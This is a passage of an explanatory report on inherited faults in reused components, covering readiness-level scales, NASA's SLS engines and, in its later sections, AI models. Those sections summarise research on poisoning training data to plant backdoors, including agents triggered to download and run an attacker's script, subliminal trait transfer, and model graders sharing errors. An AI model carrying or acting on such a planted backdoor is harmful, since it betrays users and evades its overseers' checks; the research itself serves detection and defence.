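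The method does not scale well, however. With 1,000 parts, spending ten minutes on each pair would take about 83,000 hours before anyone had examined any interface in detail. A large project therefore has to group its parts and apply the matrix to the groups first. This hides the interfaces inside each group, but in the engine study, teams in the same group were better at finding changes without formal help.

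A team that cannot examine every interface closely could start with those that cross a boundary between groups or companies, and with old connections that will carry new loads, signals or data. This would be safer than relying on engineers to say which interfaces matter, because engineers in the engine study had mistaken strong interfaces between groups for weak ones.

The documents can also give false reassurance. Pratt & Whitney had a requirements document that was supposed to encourage teams in different groups to talk, and teams had to update it regularly. In two cases, teams satisfied the stated requirements and saw no need to talk to each other. Talking would have revealed additional loads passing between their components. The document did not mention these loads, and they later caused problems. On Mars Climate Orbiter, the specification was correct, but it did not lead anyone to check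 the file.

Brady argues that such tools are valuable mainly because they help people have a meaningful discussion. A reviewer can test whether an owner understands an interface by asking what would happen if one of the agreed values changed. On the Huygens link, nobody had worked out how the receiver would respond to a slightly faster stream of data. An owner who tried to answer that question would have had to investigate, because collecting signatures on the control document would not have provided the answer.

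Naming owners may also discourage everyone else from looking. The turbine team arranged to meet the fan team because it had noticed a connection itself, and a stricter division of responsibility might have led its engineers to leave the matter to somebody else. Projects therefore need to leave time for conversations that the matrix does not call for. The car company in the warranty study took a small step in this direction by giving its engineers an online organisation chart to help them see the whole project and find the right person to ask.

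## Rating readiness without missing integration risk

Even when every interface has an owner, a manager needs to know which parts and connections are furthest from working. Many aerospace and defence projects use the technology readiness level (TRL), which rates from 1 to 9 how far engineers have demonstrated a technology. The scale works poorly for inherited parts. Assessors may never rate an old part because they are looking for new technology, or they may carry over its 9 from another system.

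### The nine levels

NASA created the scale in the 1970s, and formal definitions followed in 1989, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025). The table gives shortened versions of the definitions in the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress.

| TRL | What engineers have done |
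|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles |
| 2 | Formulated a concept or application |
| 3 | Shown by analysis and experiment that the critical function can work |
| 4 | Validated a component or breadboard (a rough working assembly) in a laboratory |
| 5 | Validated a component or breadboard in a relevant environment |
| 6 | Demonstrated a model or prototype in a relevant environment |
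| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in an operational environment |
| 8 | Completed the actual system and qualified it by test |
| 9 | Operated the actual system successfully on missions |

A relevant environment simulates the most important and most stressful conditions of service, while an operational environment covers all of them. At higher levels of the scale, the tested article is more like the final product and the test is more like real use. The same valve can therefore have a high rating for one spacecraft and a low one for another.

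The scale spread to the defence department in the 1990s and later to the energy and transport departments. GAO advises projects to reach level 7 before integrating a technology into a product, but accepts level 6 for space equipment, which engineers often cannot test in its real environment. Before a major weapons programme can enter full engineering development, federal law requires an official to certify, after an independent review, that its technology has worked in a relevant environment. The defence department has its own manual, the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023).

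Assessors sometimes disagree about what the readiness levels mean. NASA (2023) says unclear definitions led it to survey all its centres in 2012 and 2013, though it did not publish common guidance until 2020. Organisations interpret terms such as "relevant environment" differently, so two honest teams can give the same part different ratings.

### Deciding which technologies to rate

Assessors rate only the technologies they first identify as critical. GAO defines these as technologies that are new or novel, or used in a new or novel way, and that the system needs in order to meet its requirements on time and within budget. The defence and energy departments use similar definitions. In FedTech's *What Is Technology Readiness?* (2020), a GAO official named Persons describes the assessment as a risk assessment for truly new or novel technologies.

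The programme manager or the technology's developer usually makes the first list of candidates. They go through the work breakdown structure, which divides the project into its deliverables, and ask two sets of questions about each item. The technical questions include whether the item is new, has been modified, will work in a different environment, or could interact badly with neighbouring systems. The others include whether a poor understanding of the item could affect cost, schedule or performance. An item with at least one "yes" in each set goes on the list, which a separate assessment team then confirms or changes.

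Under these questions, an unchanged part can still be a critical technology. Ariane 5's inertial units would have qualified because they were going to fly a different trajectory, and the 737's angle-of-attack sensors might have qualified because MCAS could respond dangerously to a false reading. But a manager who believes the old and new conditions are alike will answer "no", and the part will drop out of the assessment before anyone checks that belief. To apply the definition properly, the team must already have done much of the comparison that an inheritance review requires.

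GAO warns in its guide that officials sometimes disregard critical technologies because they have long experience with them, even when the form, function or environment will change. For example, GAO found in 2002 that the US Army had overestimated the maturity of the technologies in its Crusader artillery system, which it began developing in 1994. The defence department thought the Army had failed to list all the critical technologies partly because it had long experience with some of them. The Navy similarly left several technologies off the list for its Columbia-class submarines, a $126 billion programme of 12 boats, so Congress may not have known all the risks as it committed more money.

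Rating easy items takes resources away from difficult ones, so a longer list is not always better. GAO's partial remedy is to have the team record why it included or left out each technology. A reviewer can then challenge an omission, which is hard to do when the old part does not appear on the list.

### When a proven part loses its 9

A part that does enter the assessment may still get the wrong rating. NASA's systems engineering handbook states that a proven part no longer has a rating of 9 once its design or environment has changed. This follows from the definitions of levels 6 to 9, which all require a demonstration in conditions like those of the intended use. If a valve has worked for years in Earth orbit but nobody has shown that it works at the lower temperatures of a new mission, it does not yet meet that requirement. The team may be able to restore a high rating quickly by showing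 that the old tests already covered those temperatures.

The experts GAO consulted thought a readiness rating stays valid for only one to six months, depending on how fast the technology is changing. An old valve changes much more slowly than a new sensor, so its rating should last longer. But a project that accepts a rating of 9 from a mission flown ten years ago is relying on an assessment that may be older than the project's requirements.

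Projects have reasons to resist a lower rating. If a part falls below level 6, the project may have to pay for tests, write a plan for maturing the technology, or find an alternative. It may also fail to meet the standard for its next approval. GAO observes that managers may accept immature technology because they need its promised performance to get funding, and that contractors tend to be most optimistic before they win a contract. The proposers in NASA's planetary mission competitions had the same incentive to claim heritage.

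Some resistance is reasonable, because a new label or a slightly different bolt does not justify repeating a full test programme. In such cases, the manager should have to show that the difference does not matter, which would support the rating of 9 better than the part's flight history does.

The Aerospace Corporation (2013) proposes a separate Heritage Readiness Level, with criteria written for reused hardware. The handbook by ECSS (2017), the European space standards body, includes a table that links TRLs to categories of heritage.

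### Rating the connections

An inherited part may have reached level 9 on the TRL scale in a different system, so its rating provides evidence about its connections in that system and little about its connections in the new one. Many of the experts GAO consulted think the scale already covers integration, because its upper levels require engineers to demonstrate the technology inside a system. That reasoning is fair for a new technology, because its first system is the one under assessment.

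Integration readiness levels (IRLs) rate each connection separately, from level 1, where engineers have done little more than identify the interface, to level 9, where the connection has worked on real missions. Sauser, Forbes and colleagues (2009) present the scale as a complement to TRLs and draw on Henderson and Clark's distinction between knowing the components and knowing how they work together.

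A research group at Stevens Institute of Technology proposed in 2006 to combine the two scales into a system readiness level (SRL). The engineers put the TRLs in a column and the IRLs in a square matrix, divide every rating by 9, and multiply the matrix by the column. For part i, the result is

SRL_i = (1/m_i) × Σ_j (IRL_ij / 9) × (TRL_j / 9)

Here m_i is the number of parts that part i connects to, counting itself. Each part's connection to itself gets a 9, and two parts with no connection get a 0. The system's SRL is the average of the SRL_i, so a perfect system scores 1.

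Suppose a sensor sends readings to a computer, which controls a motor. All three parts are inherited and have a TRL of 9. The computer has controlled this motor on many missions, so that connection also rates 9. But nobody has connected this sensor to this computer before, so that connection rates 1.

| Part | Calculation | SRL |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | (1 + 1/9) / 2 | 0.56 |
| Computer | (1/9 + 1 + 1) / 3 | 0.70 |
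| Motor | (1 + 1) / 2 | 1.00 |
| Whole system | Average of the three | 0.75 |

A list of TRLs would have shown three perfect ratings. The SRLs of the sensor and the computer are an improvement because they point to the problem between them. The system's score of 0.75 is less useful because it makes the system look three-quarters finished, even though the system does not work at all if the computer cannot read the sensor.

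### What the multiplication means

Kujawski (2013), in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, objected that several major defence programmes had adopted the SRL before anyone had adequately examined its realism and mathematics. TRLs and IRLs are ordinal, meaning that they rank levels without measuring the distance between them, so the SRL's matrix operations make it look more quantitative than it is. A technology at level 8 is not twice as ready as one at level 4, and moving from 8 to 9 may take much more or much less work than moving from 3 to 4.

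Suppose a second system has the same three parts, but both of its connections rate 5. It also scores 0.75. The definitions don't require the middle level to count as 5, though. A team could give it 7 points or 3 and adjust the neighbouring levels to keep them all in the same order. The second system would score 0.88 with 7 points and look readier than the first, but with 3 points it would score 0.63 and look less ready. The ranking would change even though the engineers had learned nothing new about either system.

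Engineers had already raised this objection to risk priority numbers, which are common in manufacturing. These numbers multiply several rankings, such as the severity of a failure, and the product has no clear meaning, although sorting failures by severity alone is valid.

Averaging can also hide a failure, as in Speece's scoring of inherited parts, and would do so even if the ratings were true measurements. In a chain of 100 parts where every part and connection rates 9 except one connection in the middle, which rates 1, the system scores 0.994.

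The formula can also give a system a higher score when engineers overlook a dangerous connection. In the three-part example, suppose they do not notice that the computer depends on the sensor. They enter 0 for the connection instead of 1, and it drops out of the calculation because the formula divides only by the connections they have listed. All three parts then score 1, and the system's score rises from 0.75 to 1. This is a practical concern, since experts on Pratt & Whitney's jet engine left some critical interfaces off their list.

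### The case for using the ratings anyway

Sauser (2012) calls the SRL a descriptive model of how the maturity of technologies and their integration affects a system. On this view, Kujawski's objection shows that managers should not treat the number as a measurement, but filling in the matrix can still be useful because engineers have to ask which parts connect and what evidence they have for each connection. If two teams rate the same interface 3 and 8, they can discuss why their ratings differ.

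GAO makes a similar case for TRLs, which it says give developers, managers and officials a common language for discussing risk. It also lists uses of the SRL that do not depend on its exact value, such as tracking one system's progress over time. Several programmes have used the SRL successfully, according to GAO, but it has a much shorter history than TRLs. Researchers have since built statistical models to check TRLs and IRLs for consistency, which may make the ratings more reliable but do not solve the problem of averaging.

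This defence justifies the matrix better than the final score. A team that wants a discussion could show managers the individual ratings and point out the lowest. In the example, managers would learn more from "the sensor has never worked with this computer" than from 0.75. If they insist on a single number, the lowest rating is at least valid for ordinal data, and many good connections cannot hide it.

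An inherited connection can also get a high IRL just because it has worked before, as an inherited part can get a high TRL. The 737's sensors had been sending readings to its computers for years, so an assessor might well have given that connection a 9 despite its new role in MCAS. GAO wants assessors to check what engineers tested and in what environment. This check would also have helped with the support structure on H3's eighth flight, because the structure's makers relied on trials of the fairing.

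In 2025 the defence department adopted another scale, human readiness levels, to rate how ready a technology is for the people who will use it. The scale could prompt a review of inherited assumptions about operators, such as Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, but only if assessors ask for evidence from actual users.

### Whether ratings predict cost and delay

The best-known evidence comes from a 1999 GAO report that compared the maturity of several products' technologies with what happened to the products' budgets and schedules. GAO reproduces four of the cases.

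| Product | TRLs at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche military helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armour submunition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

GAO concludes that TRLs have been reliable indicators of how technologies fare in product development. The four cases are consistent with this, but they are too few to separate the effect of readiness from other differences between the products. The two troubled products were weapons and the other two were commercial. Comanche depended on five new technologies and the satellite on one. GAO also notes that changes to Comanche's scope, funding and pace contributed to its problems.

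Later cases look similar. In 2008 GAO found that 42 of the 44 critical technologies in the Army's Future Combat Systems were still immature after five years and $12 billion, and the government cancelled the programme in 2011. A joint military and civilian weather satellite programme began with only one of 14 critical technologies mature, and it went over budget and fell behind schedule. Barley and colleagues found that optimism about readiness contributed to overruns on NASA's planetary missions. But auditors, like accident investigators, write mainly about cases that went wrong.

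*Technology Readiness Levels at 40*, a later study by Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, examines how the scale is used and the challenges it presents. It points out that organisations base multi-million-dollar decisions on TRL data. Other researchers have complained that the scale is subjective, ignores integration and does not indicate how hard the next level will be to reach. These criticisms identify weaknesses in the scale but do not measure how well it predicts results.

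There is therefore reasonably good evidence that a low TRL predicts overruns, but much weaker evidence that a high TRL justifies confidence, particularly in an inherited part. The GAO comparison covers cost and delay during development, so it does not show whether products with high ratings fail less often in service.

### Old engines on a new rocket

The Space Launch System (SLS), NASA's rocket for sending astronauts to the Moon, shows how expensive it can be to integrate equipment with an excellent record. In 2010 Congress directed NASA to build the rocket using existing contracts and modified equipment, much of it from the Space Shuttle. NASA and Congress expected reuse to be cheaper and faster than starting again.

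The main engine, the RS-25, had flown on 135 Shuttle missions and undergone 3,000 ground tests. NASA had 16 of the engines left, and the rocket's side boosters would also use steel structures that had flown before. Based on that record, an assessor could easily have given both systems a readiness rating of 9.

The NASA inspector general's audit *NASA's Management of the Space Launch System Booster and Engine Contracts* (2023) found that four contracts originally worth $7 billion over 14 years would now cost at least $13.1 billion over nearly 25 years. It attributes the growth partly to the assumption that inherited technology would bring large savings. Developing and updating systems and integrating them with the old components was much more complex than NASA had expected.

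Much of the work on the engine involved connecting it to the new rocket. The RS-25 would get hotter than on the Shuttle, so it needed new insulation. Its controller, the electronics that operate the engine and communicate with the rocket, was incompatible with the new power and data systems, and manufacturers no longer made many of its parts. The contractor, Aerojet Rocketdyne, planned to adapt a controller from another engine, then found it had to develop a new one. Adapting the 16 engines cost $581 million, $238 million more than the first estimate.

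Five of the 16 were finished when the contract ended in 2020, but NASA moved only $10.9 million of unfinished work to the next contract, about 2 per cent of what it had already spent.

The boosters needed a fifth segment to carry more propellant. Their insulation also had to change, because the Shuttle version contained asbestos. The new material caused trouble during manufacturing and qualification, and engineers spent two years and hundreds of tests on a redesign. The problem caused $365 million in overruns and delayed the booster work by a year, though it did not delay delivery of the whole rocket.

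Most of the $6 billion increase cannot be blamed on inheritance, however. NASA also ordered more equipment, including 18 new engines, and two of the contracts include work for Constellation, an earlier, cancelled Moon programme. NASA OIG attributes at least $370.5 million of the growth in the booster contract to underestimated effort. Adding the engine overrun brings the total to about $0.6 billion, or a tenth of the increase. If the insulation overruns are a separate sum, the share rises to about a sixth.

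NASA accepted all eight of the audit's recommendations at least in part, but said that it disagreed with the facts as presented. The inspector general complained that NASA had not specified which facts it disputed. NASA officials also maintained that adapting the RS-25 took less effort than developing and testing a new engine would have. They may be right. Nobody built a new engine to compare, and one would have needed its own controller and insulation as well as everything else. The overruns show that NASA underestimated the cost of reuse, but they don't show that reuse was the wrong choice.

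SLS launched successfully in November 2022 with four engines that had each flown three to 12 times on the Shuttle. Those flights were good evidence that the engines could fly again, but they gave little indication of how much work it would take to connect them to a different rocket.

NASA later set a goal of halving the cost of future rockets. In *NASA's Transition of the Space Launch System to a Commercial Services Contract*, the inspector general called this "highly unrealistic" and estimated that each rocket of the next version would cost at least $2.5 billion to produce, not counting systems engineering and integration.

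## Tracing the faults an AI system inherits from its components

AI developers also build mostly from existing parts. Most of their current products depend on a large language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Its makers train it on a huge collection of text, adjusting billions of numbers called weights until it predicts the text well. They then train it further, a stage called post-training, so that it follows instructions, uses tools and refuses harmful requests. A base model is a trained model that others adapt or build into products. Fine-tuning means training such a model further for a narrower purpose.

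### What developers reuse

| Component | What it is | A fault it can pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model weights | The numbers that determine how a trained model responds | A hidden response to a particular phrase |
| Tokenizer | The program that divides text into tokens, the pieces a model reads and writes | A token that hardly ever appeared in training |
| Training data | The text and examples the model learns from | Documents that an attacker planted |
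| Grader model | A model that scores another model's answers | Approval of mistakes the grader would make itself |
| Training environment | Simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards | A scoring error that rewards the wrong behaviour |
| Numerical libraries | Shared code, including compilers, that runs the model's arithmetic on particular chips | A calculation that loses the best answer |
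| Test software | Question sets and programs that measure performance | A wrong answer key |

Even a team that trains its own model reuses much of this list. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a study of hidden faults, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes from scratch, so they inherited no weights. But they took the models' design from Alibaba's Qwen3 and most of the training text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The training software, practice tasks and test questions also came from other people's projects, and a Claude model judged some of the results.

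These components also have interfaces, and an early fault arose at the one between the tokenizer and the model. In 2023 researchers found that some GPT models could not repeat certain strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". The tokenizer had a separate token for this string, but the string was apparently too rare in the training text for the models to learn to use the token.

### Why weights are hard to inspect

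A programmer who inherits source code can find the function that checks passwords and read it, though reading does not always reveal a fault, as Heartbleed showed. A file of weights contains nothing comparable to read. A model with 4 billion parameters is essentially a list of 4 billion numbers. Each behaviour usually depends on a great many of them, and each of those numbers also affects other behaviours.

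Developers therefore learn about a model mainly by giving it inputs and examining its outputs, so they miss any fault that appears only on inputs nobody tries. Hu and colleagues planted such a fault in some of their models. At the largest size, the faulty models averaged 58.5 per cent on a set of general tests, and the clean model averaged 58.3 per cent.

### Planting a fault with 250 documents

The fault in that experiment was a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers had planted backdoors in neural networks by 2017, and by 2024 they had shown that some could survive safety training. Work on poisoning a language model's original training data usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1 per cent, which for a large model is an impractical amount of text.

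Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions tested whether the share of poisoned documents in the training data matters. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more clean text, usually about 20 tokens per parameter. The team mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger and then random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

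The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The attack worked on the largest model even though it had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. The researchers trained a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the requests contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

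These results suggest that spot checks of training data are a weak safeguard. If all the documents had been about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training text would have contained about 155 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have had a 1.6 per cent chance of seeing at least one poisoned document.

However, writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues do not claim that 250 documents would be enough for a more complicated one. Today's leading models also have far more than 13 billion parameters.

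### Whether later training removes the fault

Evidence is mixed on whether a downstream developer (a person or firm that builds on a model someone else trained) can remove a backdoor by fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one backdoor, and that the backdoors they planted during original training did not survive post-training. But they call earlier findings inconclusive and say they did not test realistic safety training.

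*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which attackers controlled 0.1 per cent of the original training data. Three of the four kinds of attack measurably survived post-training. The exception was an attack that made the model comply with harmful requests.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also reports a backdoor of this kind that did not last. Corrupting about 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2 per cent) made the attack succeed on over 90 per cent of prompts with the trigger. Clean preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then deactivated the backdoor.

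Hu and colleagues planted a more dangerous behaviour in agents that type commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made them download and run a script from an attacker's website. The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic" in one version and a rare string of punctuation marks in the other. The poisoned documents stated this rule in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a routine repair. The models then went through three clean stages of post-training: worked examples, preference training, and practice on command-line tasks.

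The table shows how often the backdoor still worked at the end. The researchers gave the agent each prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower.

| Parameters | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Before post-training, the models rarely produced the command because they had not yet learned the format of a conversation with a user. The backdoor emerged after the worked examples taught them that format, so a developer who tested the model before adapting it would have found little. Like the unprotected conversion in Ariane's guidance software, the fault became apparent only under new conditions.

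The results may differ depending on whether later training covers the behaviour that the backdoor controls. The preference training that removed a backdoor taught models to refuse harmful requests, which was the behaviour the backdoor undermined. Hu and colleagues took their preference data from the same public collection, but that data presumably had little to do with running scripts, and training on it left their backdoor almost unchanged. This explanation also fits the earlier experiment's exception, but it does not obviously explain why the backdoors of Souly and colleagues disappeared.

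Hu and colleagues also needed far more poisoned documents than the 250 that produced gibberish. Their 0.1 per cent came to about 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times as many. With 2,500 documents, the rare-string trigger worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single model. The figure of 250 is therefore a poor guide to how easily someone could plant a harmful action that survives post-training.

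Because nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues recommend checks on the agent's actions, such as running it in an isolated environment and asking a person to approve risky commands. Like the Therac-20's interlocks, these checks can prevent harm even when nobody knows where the fault is.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. A reader may find nothing to object to in such data, unlike in poisoned documents.

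In the method described by Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never receives the instruction about cats, but it may name cats much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but for only four animals in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

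They explained the effect by the weights that the teacher and student share at the start. In a simplified version of the argument, let d be the small change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher. For any input, the teacher's output differs from the original's by about Jd, where J is a matrix showing how the output responds to a small change in each weight. If the student starts from the original weights and takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights move in the direction

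JᵀJd

Multiplying this by d shows how far the step points towards the teacher:

dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²

This cannot be negative, whatever the input. Training the student to copy the teacher's lists of numbers therefore tends to move all its weights towards the teacher's, and the student may acquire the teacher's love of cats as a result. If the student starts from different weights, the difference between the outputs is no longer Jd, so the argument fails. Transfer is still possible in that case, but the argument no longer gives a reason to expect it.

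Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Transfer was strongest when the added set was of moderate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the student's standing instructions. In one test, the student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when it had the same instructions as in training, but in 12.9 per cent when it had none.

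They also located the effect inside the model. Most of it vanished when they switched off the added weights wherever the word "Qwen" appeared in the instructions. Researchers can therefore learn something from weights, but these researchers already knew which trait to look for.

### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely required a shared base model, and several later attempts without one also failed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in both directions, using three animals. When OLMo taught Qwen, Qwen named each animal less often than before training. When Qwen taught OLMo, the largest gain was for dogs, from 11.9 to 13.2 per cent. The paper concludes that transfer did not occur.

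*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that an ability can also pass through unrelated data. A Qwen model trained to count letters answered 11,000 unrelated prompts. A student with the same base model became better at counting letters after training on those answers, though it still scored far below its teacher's 97.6 per cent. A Nemotron student scored 9.5 per cent, almost the same as the 9.3 per cent scored by a Nemotron model trained on an ordinary teacher's answers.

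A weak effect did appear with far more data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes two student models, one Qwen and one Llama, trained on the same million lists of numbers from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

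Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what the teacher and student had in common. They used two families of small research models, Pythia and OLMo, and compared each student with control students that learned from ordinary teachers. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control to name the target animal, and the typical gain when this happened.

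| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

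Transfer therefore does not strictly require a shared base model, but sharing one makes a large difference. Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer when training all of a student's weights, whereas Nief and colleagues had not. The two teams used different models, so both results may be correct. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often required training the student for so long that its general command of language suffered.

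While preparing this comparison, Tang and colleagues found an inherited fault in their own materials. They had planned to use public models labeled as having different starting weights, but the weights had not come from different random seeds, so they trained two replacements. Anyone who trusted the labels could have mistaken transfer between models with the same starting weights for transfer between models with different ones.

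In one common training method, the student learns from the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that, with this extra information, a shared base model no longer gave a consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This transfer is easier to explain than transfer through numbers, because the probabilities include those for animal names. When the researchers removed 43 animal-name tokens from the calculation, transfer fell sharply.

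Cleaning the training data may not remove an inherited trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. But when Tang and colleagues kept only the frequency of each number and discarded the order, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained in Pythia and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. A reviewer would do better to ask which model generated the training data and whether it shares a base model with the student. Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, so it is much less certain how easily a dangerous trait would pass in ordinary development.

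### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers often use one model to grade another because human graders are slow and expensive. The second model is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. On Ariane 5's first flight, for example, the backup guidance unit didn't help because it ran the same software as the active one.

Kim, Garg and colleagues examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

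Shared components explain part of this agreement. In the larger set, having the same basic architecture raised agreement by 7.6 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by 6.6. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

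The figure of 60 per cent does not measure inherited faults alone. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone who half understands the subject. And if the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right one and appear to share an error.

The agreement matters when one model checks another. Suppose a model gets 10 per cent of four-option questions wrong, and a second model with the same error rate checks it by answering the same questions. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1 per cent of questions and will give the same wrong answer, which passes the check, on about 0.3 per cent. Now suppose the checker also fails on half of the questions that the first model gets wrong, and chooses the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases. Then 3 per cent of the answers are wrong and pass the check, about nine times as many as before.

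*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models as judges of written answers, without giving them an answer key. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model correct on 71 per cent of questions and a Llama model on 67 per cent. But on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen model 41. All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy.

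Choosing a grader from another company may therefore help less than a developer expects. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each combination of judge and model on questions with known answers. Where possible, it is safer to use a check that does not rely on a model's opinion, such as running a program to see whether it works. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

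### Three bugs at Anthropic

Numerical libraries can also contain latent faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) identifies three causes of the worse answers some Claude models gave in August and early September 2025. One was an old fault in a compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a particular chip.

To choose each token of an answer, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most probable token on Google's TPU chips, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so different parts of the calculation could give the highest probability to different tokens.

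In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed code that corrected the mismatch, and its engineers removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault. To save time, the system used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, and the compiled version of this method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together.

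The engineers reasonably removed the workaround because they had found the cause of the problem it was written for, but they did not know that it also protected against something else. The Therac-25's manufacturer made a similar mistake when it left out the old machine's interlocks. Comparing the system's choices with and without the workaround across many configurations might have exposed the fault before release.

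Anthropic's usual tests did not reveal the fault, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It also came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems.

During the investigation, the engineers learned that the exact method, once too inefficient to use, had become practical. They switched to it and accepted a slight loss of efficiency. Like the alignment function on Ariane 5, the approximation had stayed in use after the main reason for it was gone.

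The other two bugs were newer. From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8 per cent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error much more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16 per cent of those requests. A separate configuration mistake sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The case shows that a change to new code can expose a fault in an old component that nobody has altered. It is not evidence that old components are generally worse, because new changes started or triggered all three problems.

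### The case for a shared base model

A widely used base model gets far more testing than most downstream developers could do themselves. Suppose a fault spoils one answer in 100,000. A company that sends the model 1,000 requests a day would see the fault about once every 100 days and might dismiss it as a fluke. If 1,000 such companies use the model, the fault appears about ten times a day, and the provider has a much better chance of noticing a pattern. Anthropic began its investigation because users kept reporting poor answers.

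One repair can also help many users. When Anthropic withdrew the faulty code from its own servers, its customers did not have to do anything. Anthropic also gave the compiler's engineers a short program that reproduced the fault and worked with them on a correction, which could help others who use the same operation.

Fixes are harder to distribute when developers have their own copies of a model's weights. A firm that has fine-tuned a faulty model first has to learn that a corrected version exists, and may then have to repeat the fine-tuning on it. The spacecraft teams that copied flight software from one another had the same difficulty.

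Heavy use also exposes some faults much better than others. It will probably reveal an error that ordinary requests cause, but a backdoor can remain hidden through any number of them. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line tasks without the backdoor's trigger. Switching to another company's base model may not remove the risk either, because both companies may have trained on the same poisoned web pages.

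## Deciding who re-examines a reused AI model

Suppose a developer releases the weights of a language model. A second firm fine-tunes the model on medical notes, and a third builds the result into an assistant that answers patients' messages and books appointments. Both firms have changed the model or how it is used, so somebody should check whether it is still suitable. The table shows what each party typically knows and tests, and its usual position under European Union rules.

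| Party | Knows | Tests | Position under EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Training data, methods and early test results | General abilities and foreseeable dangers | Provider of the model |
| Fine-tuner | Its own added data, and whatever the developer published | The narrower task | Usually not a provider of the model |
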